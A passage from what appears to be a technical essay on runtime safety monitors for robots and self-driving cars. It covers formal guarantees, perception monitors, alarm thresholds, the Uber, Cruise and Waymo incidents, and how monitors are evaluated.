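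They also found collisions that the formula misses. Suppose the front car can brake at no more than 0.3 g and the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 1 g or more. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well behind the front one. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front one starts to brake, so the two could collide before the rear car has slowed. The corrected distance is 1.4 metres. The original proof assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum, so it is still valid, but an engineer might use the formula where that assumption doesn't hold.

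### Reachable sets and barrier functions

A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second towards a rack one metre away needs 1.33 metres to brake even if it responds instantly, so a collision is already unavoidable. A good rule has to prevent such states as well as collisions.

A stopping-distance formula identifies these states for simple machines, and engineers can calculate reachable sets for more complicated ones. A reachable set contains every state a system could enter within a given time, under all the commands, disturbances and movements of people that the model allows. Before approving a command, a monitor can calculate everywhere the vehicle could be while carrying out the command and then braking fully, and everywhere a nearby worker could walk in that time. If the two areas don't overlap, the command is safe under the model.

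Engineers can also work backwards from the set of catastrophic states. They add every state from which no available action is sure to avoid the set, and repeat this until there is nothing left to add. The states outside the final set are those from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls these states the winning region and uses them to construct a "shield", a monitor that corrects any output that would take the system out of the region.

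The calculation grows quickly with the number of variables. If engineers divide each variable into 100 values, a model with two variables has 10,000 states and one with six has a trillion. They therefore often use rougher estimates that exclude some safe states.

Control barrier functions, which some of the monitors described earlier use to alter commands, avoid listing the states. In the earlier example, the monitor limited how quickly h, the warehouse vehicle's distance to the worker minus half a metre, could fall. That function ignores the vehicle's braking limits, so it might demand more braking than the vehicle can deliver. A better choice subtracts the braking distance too:

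h = d − 0.5 − v²/2b

When the vehicle brakes at its full rate b, the distance d and the braking distance shrink equally fast, so h stays constant. Full braking therefore always satisfies the rule, which means the rule never requires more braking than the vehicle can deliver. For example, if b is 1.5 metres per second squared and the vehicle is travelling at 2 metres per second, the earlier rule that h may fall by no more than h per second still allows it to accelerate slightly when it is 4 metres from the worker. At 3 metres, it must brake at about 0.6 metres per second squared, and at 1.83 metres, it must brake fully.

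All of these methods still need a value for b. On the wet floor, they would fail for the same reason as the simple threshold.

### What the proof covers

When engineers prove a rule correct, they prove that the invariant will always hold if the system starts in a safe state, moves and takes measurements as the model describes, and responds within the stated time.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) produced such a proof for the RSS following distance using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The key condition is that the rear car's stopping point never lies ahead of the front car's. The proof covers every controller that stays within the permitted accelerations, so the way the car plans its driving needs no further proof. Strauss and Mitsch also state explicitly that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's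 maximum, which is the assumption behind the collisions that Koopman and colleagues found.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a robot avoids obstacles even with uncertain sensor readings and disturbances to its motors. They also proved that the safety conditions still let the robot follow a route and pass through intersections. This is a stronger form of permissiveness than SMOF's because the robot completes a task.

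A further monitor can check during operation whether the model still fits reality. Strauss and Mitsch generate one automatically from their proof. It compares successive measurements and checks whether the model allows the change between them. When the warehouse vehicle brakes on a dry floor, it should slow by 0.15 metres per second in a tenth of a second. If it slows by only half that, the model no longer applies and neither does the guarantee. The monitor would probably detect this too late to prevent a collision during the same stop. The check would be much more useful if the vehicle had braked lightly a few metres earlier, as Koopman and colleagues suggest.

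Even a proof whose assumptions all hold is only one part of a safety case. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified safety system that supervises a nuclear inspection robot. It notes that a full argument must also define the robot's safe states, explain how it recovers and deal with faults in its equipment. For instance, the argument must establish separately whether stopping is safe.

A proved rule can nevertheless protect against situations that nobody foresaw. A rule about distance applies whether the vehicle approaches a worker because of a planning bug, a hacked network or the worker's unexpected short cut. *MakSafe* (2026) similarly contrasts testing cars in isolated scenarios with setting rules that constrain their behaviour in general.

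The exception is a cause that also makes the monitor fail. If the airport robot's monitor looked up the prohibited zones on the same map as the planner, an error in the map would make both fail. The hazard analysis therefore recommended marking the zones on the ground so that the robot could detect them without a map. In 2016, a security robot at a shopping centre in Silicon Valley ran into a toddler who had fallen over, because it failed to detect the child. A rule about distance would not have helped unless the monitor had better sensors.

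Nor does a monitor protect against a hazard for which nobody wrote an invariant. If the warehouse vehicle takes a bend too fast and its load topples onto someone, it may have kept the required distance throughout. In 2017, a security robot of the same model as the one in Silicon Valley fell down a flight of stairs in Washington, D.C., and landed in a fountain. A rule about obstacles might well have missed this, since a downward staircase is a gap in the floor. (LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* does list "must not fall" as a fifth invariant for the airport robot, although Masson's thesis has only four.)

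Engineers can look for missing invariants in existing documents. Schirmer (2026) examines how to turn aviation safety documents into monitors for drones. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (2026) breaks legal and safety principles for driving into smaller goals, translates these into rules and keeps only the rules that pass verification. Both approaches draw on experience from many earlier accidents. But verification can only show that a rule meets its stated goal, so a hazard missing from the documents may still be missing from the rules.

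### What a monitor can enforce

Monitors cannot enforce some requirements, however carefully engineers write them. Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for computer security monitors, such as firewalls, that follow a program step by step and halt it before it breaks a policy.

Such a monitor can observe only the steps the program has taken so far. It must evaluate each run without comparing it with other possible runs. It must also reject a run as soon as the steps so far are unacceptable, even if a later step might have put things right, because the program could stop at any moment. Finally, it must be able to detect any bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any policy meeting these conditions is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens.

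"The vehicle never exceeds 2 metres per second" is a safety property. "The vehicle eventually delivers its load" is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because however long the vehicle has been standing in an aisle, it could still deliver the load later. A halting monitor can't enforce liveness properties, and halting the vehicle would make delivery less likely.

The result is essentially the same if the safety bag replaces a forbidden step with a permitted one, as some do. It also explains why SMOF has to check permissiveness before the robot starts operating. Permissiveness concerns what the robot could still do, which cannot be determined from a record of a single run. Safety rules alone cannot rule out a useless monitor, because a monitor that forbids everything satisfies every safety property.

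The reverse of Schneider's result doesn't hold, because there are safety properties that no such monitor can enforce. "The vehicle delivers its load within ten minutes" is a safety property, since a violation is recognisable once the ten minutes are up, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and give the exact conditions under which a policy is enforceable.

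This distinction matters even more for machines that move. A security monitor can halt a program just before a forbidden step, but a safety bag can't prevent a collision by blocking the command to accelerate once the vehicle is too close to stop. Its rules must therefore apply earlier, while it can still prevent the collision. Margins and warning states serve this purpose.

Later researchers showed that more powerful monitors can also enforce some liveness properties. These monitors can insert actions, suppress them, or delay them until the outcome is clear. In an online shop, for example, a monitor could hold a customer's payment until the seller has supplied the goods. This is much harder with a robot, because a monitor can't undo a vehicle's trip down an aisle. Masson notes that inserting, deleting and delaying events does not necessarily suit systems that continually react to their surroundings.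 SMOF instead prevents dangerous combinations of values, such as a high speed with an extended arm.

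## Missed hazards, false alarms and unsafe stops

A monitor may fail to protect people even if engineers have proved its rules correct. If it doesn't detect a worker in front of a warehouse vehicle, it won't apply its distance rule. If it keeps braking for no reason, the staff may switch it off. In some places, stopping the vehicle can itself hurt someone.

### Perceiving the hazard

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often assume its perception is correct. If the monitor relies on the main controller's neural network, or even just on the same sensor, a dirty lens can cause both the monitor and the controller to fail.

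One remedy is to give the monitor its own simple sensor, such as a laser scanner, which measures distance directly and needs no neural network to interpret its readings. But Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian and only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser scanner doesn't provide enough information to tell the two apart, so a monitor that used nothing else would have to stop for both. A camera image contains the missing information, but on a busy street only a neural network can extract it, so the monitor would depend on the kind of component it was meant to guard against.

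Engineers therefore also build monitors that check the network itself. Some examine its input and raise an alarm if an image differs too much from the training data. Others examine its output, for example by running several separately trained networks and treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The network's own confidence score is unreliable because it can be high even when the network is wrong.

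A monitor's options depend on why an input is unfamiliar. Fog or a failing camera degrades the image, and a noise filter or a backup sensor may help. Neither will help a pedestrian detector trained on summer scenes to recognize people in winter coats. A network trained on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, has no category for dogs, so it can't correctly label a dog crossing the road. The monitor then needs a response that doesn't depend on a correct label.

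An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, and a familiar one is not necessarily safe. The warehouse vehicle's camera might produce any of these cases:

| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | It recognises a worker in a well-lit aisle | It misses a worker half hidden by a rack |
| Unfamiliar image | It recognises a worker in a carnival costume | It classes a dog as a cardboard box |

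A monitor that detects unfamiliar images will stop the vehicle whenever an image is unfamiliar (the bottom row), but engineers want it to stop whenever the network's output is wrong (the right-hand column). The top right case, a familiar image with a wrong output, is common. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, the best network on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, had an accuracy of almost 91%, so it misclassified about one in eleven familiar images. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs. This only approximates danger, since a vehicle that mistakes a pallet for a crate will usually avoid it anyway.

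### Letting the monitor use the network

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, propose a compromise in which the monitor uses some of the network's output and ignores the rest. They start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, whose monitor detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional program. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

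y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. For example, if k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, the monitor will detect a box half a metre high from 20 metres away. It is certain to detect a person lying on the road, 25 centimetres high, only within 7.5 metres. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If the network misses an obstacle, the monitor brakes to a full stop.

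The Perception Simplex monitor has no lane information, so it also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path. In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor takes the lane boundaries from the network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's lane, releases the accelerator without braking for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards prohibit a monitor from using unverified information of this kind.

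If the planner proposes an unsafe action, the monitor first sends it the constraint that the action would break, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new proposal. The monitor brakes only if the new proposal is also unsafe.

The researchers tested the lane information in the Carla simulator, with a stationary obstacle, no traffic and clear weather. They imitated a network that misses the obstacle by recording the network's driving commands on an empty road and replaying them with the obstacle in place. They ran each design ten times in each scene.

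| Design | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both monitors detected every dangerous obstacle. The lane information reduced needless stops from nine in ten runs to three in ten. However, ten runs without a miss rule out only miss rates above 26% with 95% confidence, and ten repetitions of nearly the same scene are weaker evidence than ten varied ones. The researchers tested the feedback to the planner separately, in a different simulator with an obstacle in the car's lane. In 29 of 39 runs, the car steered around the obstacle in time and finished its route.

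Bansal and colleagues also prove that the new design keeps the old one's guarantee. The guarantee covers only the case where the network fails to detect an obstacle and everything else works, including lane detection. For cases where lane detection also fails, let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes one if nothing stops the car, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the monitor. The last column uses example values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5.

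| Design | Probability of an accident if both detections fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 91% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 50.5% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is true only if lane errors rarely mislead the monitor or the two detections rarely fail together. They argue that a car with wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. But a brief lane error might leave the steering unchanged but still make the monitor ignore an obstacle straight ahead that the old monitor would have braked for.

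How often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together depends on what they share. The proof treats them as independent if neither one's output feeds into the other. In the experiments, a single network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data, so glare from a low sun might spoil both at once. The paper prohibits the monitor from using anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both the monitor and the detector. The same objection applies to any part of the network that feeds into both outputs, since its errors would reach the monitor through the lane boundaries.

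The guarantee therefore still holds mathematically, but only under conditions that the experiments did not test. The researchers assumed throughout that lane boundaries were correct, sensors worked and obstacles were stationary. They note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which covers much motorway driving but not a pedestrian stepping off a kerb.

### Setting the threshold

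Any monitor that relies on uncertain measurements needs a threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's monitor calculates a danger score once a second. The score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 in harmless scenes and 3 in hazardous ones. An eight-hour shift contains 28,800 checks, nearly all of them in harmless scenes.

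| Score that triggers a stop | Hazardous scenes missed | False alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | about 4,570 |
| 2 | 16% | about 655 |
| 3 | 50% | about 39 |
| 4 | 84% | about 1 |

None of these thresholds is acceptable. The engineers need a score that separates the two kinds of scene better, which usually requires better sensors or more context, such as lane boundaries. If hazardous scenes averaged 8 instead of 3, a threshold of 4 would miss about 3 in 100,000 of them and still produce one false alarm per shift.

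Designers could also make the monitor wait for several alarms in a row before acting. This filters out momentary errors, but during a one-second wait the warehouse vehicle travels two metres, and a vehicle at 45 mph travels 20 metres.

False alarms delay the people who work with a machine, and a stop that prevented an accident may look to them like just another needless one. If nearly every alarm is false, staff learn to override all of them, including the real ones. Needless braking can also cause accidents on the road, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason risks being hit from behind. In the 18 months before March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, though needless braking may not have caused any of them.

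### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety operator behind the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which detects obstacles with its own radar and camera and brakes if the driver does not. This was something close to a safety bag, with different sensors and software from Uber's, but it was switched off.

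Early accounts were a little unclear about why emergency braking was off. In May 2018, the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted a preliminary finding that it was off under computer control to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and also reported that Uber had disabled Volvo's system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives separate reasons for disabling Volvo's system and for restricting the braking in Uber's own software.

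Volvo's system switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake unit could not decide which system's commands should take priority. These were problems with integrating a monitor into the car, unrelated to how often Volvo's system gave false alarms.

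Uber built a one-second delay into its own software because of false alarms. When the software detected an emergency that required hard braking, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
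|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification changed repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The software planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It predicted a collision with a bicycle and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The delay ended, and the software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
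| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but did not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as a new, stationary object. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began and less than 4 metres away when it ended. Tempe police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. If it had started braking at that rate when the delay began, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, it would have hit Herzberg at about 19 mph instead of 39. Uber's software could not have achieved this even without the delay, because it limited both braking to 0.71 g and how quickly braking could build up. If it calculated that it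 could not avoid a collision within these limits, it slowed down gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 variations, mainly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

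These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking steadily in a straight line. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when braking would have begun, and the NTSB gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system protects pedestrians and cyclists. Still, braking could have helped without preventing the collision, because a much slower impact would have given Herzberg a far better chance of survival.

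With Volvo's system off and Uber's own braking restricted, the operator was the main protection in an emergency. She looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, and found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

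After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warnings and braking available while its own software was driving. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even if that could only make a collision less severe.

### The Cruise crash

When a driverless car has a serious problem, it usually falls back to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that this term means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

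On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while carrying out this fallback. A human-driven Nissan had hit her in the next lane, and she ended up in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a wheel on her leg.

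In a recall notice published by NHTSA, Cruise explained that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car pulled over because the software wrongly classed this impact as a side collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

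The car had some evidence that it had hit a person. Its software had tracked the pedestrian almost until the impact, and her lower legs remained visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but didn't classify or track them. The car could have driven as far as 100 feet. It stopped earlier because a wheel was spinning against her body and the software mistook this for a broken wheel-speed sensor, according to a law firm's report quoted by The Autopian.

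Engineering consultants hired by Cruise found no hardware or software failure, so the incident is the kind ISO 21448 covers, in which a vehicle does harm without malfunctioning. The fallback was a reasonable response to a minor side collision, but the software applied it to a different situation.

If a car that stays stopped in its lane for a minute has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit hard from behind, and such a crash would be about as harmful as dragging someone, then pulling over is the better choice only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. That chance is almost certainly below 1 in 1,000 after a scrape with another car, but it is far higher after a pedestrian has disappeared from view directly in front of the bumper.

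*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a follow-up article, recommends that after a crash with a pedestrian, a car should wait for a person to confirm remotely that it may move. This simple rule would have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving, and could see and hear what had happened.

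California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state said one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled its software to change how the cars behaved after a collision.

### The San Francisco power failure

Requests for human confirmation can also cause delays if many cars send them at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

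A modest increase in requests can cause a backlog. Suppose a company has 800 cars and ten remote workers, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so they keep up if each car asks once an hour. If each car asks twice for every hour it spends driving, they can keep only 600 cars moving. The other 200 wait in a queue, each for about ten minutes at a time.

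Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car. Waymo noted that the count includes ordinary stops, such as those in traffic jams. Requests clearly exceeded their usual level from about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

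*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation and at another fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the power failure.

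At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company declined to disclose how many remote workers it had per car or how long its cars had blocked traffic. (SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is presumably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.)

A single car waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out is a nuisance, but its designers could reasonably consider waiting safe. The power failure created this situation for hundreds of cars at once, and some of them also blocked one another, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing them may require moving them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car separately. Testing one car at a time would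 not reveal this hazard, however many tests the engineers ran.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as without power, so cars there request confirmation less often. This shortens the queue by making the cars less cautious, so it is safe only if they handle dark junctions well without help. The city asked the commission to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size.

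Waymo cars caused another traffic jam on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymo cars waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Dozens of cars were stranded, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

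Waymo's cars have missed hazards as well as stopping too readily. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California barred Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Programming the cars to stop less often in general would make such cases worse, so engineers have to improve how the cars distinguish a dark junction they may cross from a closed lane.

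### Choosing a safe state

A safe state depends on where the machine is, how long it can remain there and what the machines around it are doing.

| Situation | Danger of staying put | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse vehicle in front of a fire exit | It blocks people trying to escape | Roll clear, then stop |
| Car with a person underneath | Another vehicle may hit it | Stay put, switch on the hazard lights and call for help |
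| Car on a railway crossing | A train may hit it | Leave the tracks, even through a barrier |
| Hundreds of cars at dark junctions | They block ambulances and one another | Park away from traffic before a queue forms |
| Drone above a crowd | Its battery runs out | Fly to a clear area and land |

In 2026, an empty Waymo car became stuck on active railway tracks in San Diego and reversed through the crossing barrier to avoid a train, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways*. A monitor with an absolute rule against hitting obstacles would have kept the car on the tracks. Engineers can handle conflicts between safety rules by ranking them, but the monitor then has to recognise a railway crossing, which makes it more complicated and adds another possible source of error.

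A car's fallback usually has to work for only a few seconds, but an aeroplane's must work until the aircraft reaches somewhere to land. If a backup controller fails on average once in 10,000 hours, a car that needs five seconds to stop has about a 1 in 7 million chance of losing the backup during the stop, while an aeroplane an hour from the nearest runway has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it before landing. The F-16's ground-avoidance system avoids this problem by pulling the aircraft up and then returning control to the pilot, but this works only if the pilot is able to fly by then.

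A small drone can land almost anywhere, provided it avoids people. Ferreira and colleagues write that in uncontrolled settings, only neural networks can detect people in the camera images during an emergency landing. A drone that has abandoned its mission because its perception is unreliable may therefore need a neural network to land safely. Engineers can reduce this dependence by choosing landing sites before the flight and keeping the drone within reach of one, but this makes routes longer and limits where the drone can operate.

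## Testing the monitor and estimating the joint risk

A threshold or fallback that seems sensible in the design may still fail in use, so engineers have to test the monitor as well as the main controller. Simulation suits this because it lets them repeat the same dangerous scenario with the monitor on and off.

### With and without the monitor

Ferreira and colleagues describe driving experiments of this kind, in which researchers counted the serious errors that a monitor prevented and the interventions that turned out to be unnecessary. For the warehouse vehicle, the most informative pairs of runs would be these:

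| Without the monitor | With the monitor | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | No collision | The monitor prevented harm |
| Collision | Collision | The monitor missed the hazard or acted too late |
| Load delivered | Vehicle stopped on the way | The monitor intervened needlessly |
| Load delivered | Collision | The intervention caused harm, for example by stopping the vehicle in front of a forklift |

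Because simulated runs can be flaky, engineers need to repeat each scenario several times in both conditions.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) turned such comparisons into three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They score each run separately for safety and mission progress, then average over all the test cases.

- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
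- Residual hazard is the safety score that perfect perception would achieve minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability loss is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it. (The 2022 paper calls this "availability cost".)

Suppose the warehouse vehicle makes 1,000 simulated deliveries without its monitor, hits someone in 20 of them and completes the other 980. With the monitor, it hits someone in seven and completes 900. If perfect perception would prevent every collision, the safety gain is 0.013, the residual hazard is 0.007 and the availability loss is 0.08. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard without the monitor, here 0.02. The safety gain is negative if the monitor causes more harm than it prevents.

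The results depend heavily on what the engineers score. Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian ahead. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers injected faults by disturbing the camera images with smoke, glare, missing pixels and other effects. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if the detected objects changed implausibly from one image to the next. The researchers scored the same 53 runs in two ways:

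| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's errors, image by image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual images, the monitor caught about three quarters of the network's errors and raised few false alarms. But it prevented only four of the eight accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. Each run ended at the first alarm, so an early false alarm lost the rest of that run's driving time. The 80% figure exaggerates the loss, since a real car could drive on after a needless stop. The safety gain may also be overstated, because the simulated car stopped instantly.

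In a second experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and its monitor could reject sites that a neural network proposed. When the researchers scored each proposed site separately, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard was 0.195. When they scored the place where the drone would finally land, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor had removed only about a third of the hazard. If the monitor rejects every proposed site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road.

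### Different monitors, different misses

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) tests three monitors on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range engineers designed the network for. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produced during correct detections. The table shows the results for 2,212 computer-generated images.

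| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The network was wrong on about 20% of the images. Together, the monitors caught 48% of these errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the remaining availability is too low for safety-critical use.

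Combining the monitors helped because they tended to miss different errors. Separately, they missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the network's errors. All three missed the same error 52% of the time, close to the 49% (0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80) expected if their misses were independent.

The researchers then corrupted the images. With heavy random noise, the image-properties monitor missed no errors because it rejected every image, while the monitor of the network's internal values missed 94% of the errors. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the image-properties monitor missed 85% of the errors. A single miss rate for a monitor therefore means little unless engineers also state which hazards they tested it on.

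### Requests at the wrong moment

A command monitor has to check the timing of commands as well as their content. A rover's request to drive may be safe now but dangerous a second later, when another activity has started. In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues tested how well the lowest software layer of Dala, an experimental rover at LAAS, protects itself against badly timed requests. This layer controls the rover's wheels, laser scanner, mapping, navigation and communications.

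The researchers wrote one valid script for an exploration mission and made 300 altered copies by deleting, inserting or reordering requests. The program that runs the scripts rejected seven of these as obviously faulty. The researchers ran the other 293 on a simulated robot, because a real one might have behaved dangerously.

A separate program then checked the logs of requests and replies against 21 safety properties, which fall into four groups. A module must not act before it is initialised. Some requests must interrupt activities already running. Certain activities may start only after others have finished, and certain pairs of activities may never run together.

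The researchers compared three versions of the layer. They built the first with GenoM, the laboratory's standard tool, which protects only the first two groups of properties. They built the other two with BIP, a method for deriving software from a formal model.

| Version | Necessary interventions that it made correctly | Runs with an apparent miss | Runs that hung | Runs without a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
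| GenoM | 93.1% | 74 | 0 | 74.1% |
| Early BIP | 96.3% | 40 | 42 | 72.7% |
| Later BIP | 99.7% | 11 | 1 | 95.9% |

GenoM's overall figure of 93.1% is misleading. It is high only because most of the situations that required an intervention involved the two groups of properties that GenoM protected. GenoM made none of the necessary interventions for the other two groups, so a different set of scripts could have produced a much lower figure from the same software.

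The tests also found mistakes in versions derived from formal models. The early BIP version never enforced the rule that some activities must finish before others start, because its developers had accidentally left a connection out of the model. The one run that hung in the later version revealed a defect in the program that translates the model into code, so the running code did not match the model whose properties the developers had proved.

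The researchers examined the 11 runs with apparent misses in the later version by hand and concluded that the test oracle was wrong each time. There is a short delay between the robot's software handling a message and the log recording it, so two nearly simultaneous events can appear in the wrong order. The same delay could make a real miss look like correct behaviour, and a review of suspicious runs would not catch it. Powell and colleagues therefore recommend observing extremely critical systems in finer detail.

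Running the scripts took about 25 hours, and checking the logs took about 30 minutes. Because the checks used the logs, the researchers could correct an oracle or add a property without repeating the runs.

### Tests from the monitor's rules and records

A monitor's rules can also guide the search for new tests. In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020) ran a falsification search, using an optimiser to look for the tested car's worst violations of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules in simulated motorway traffic.

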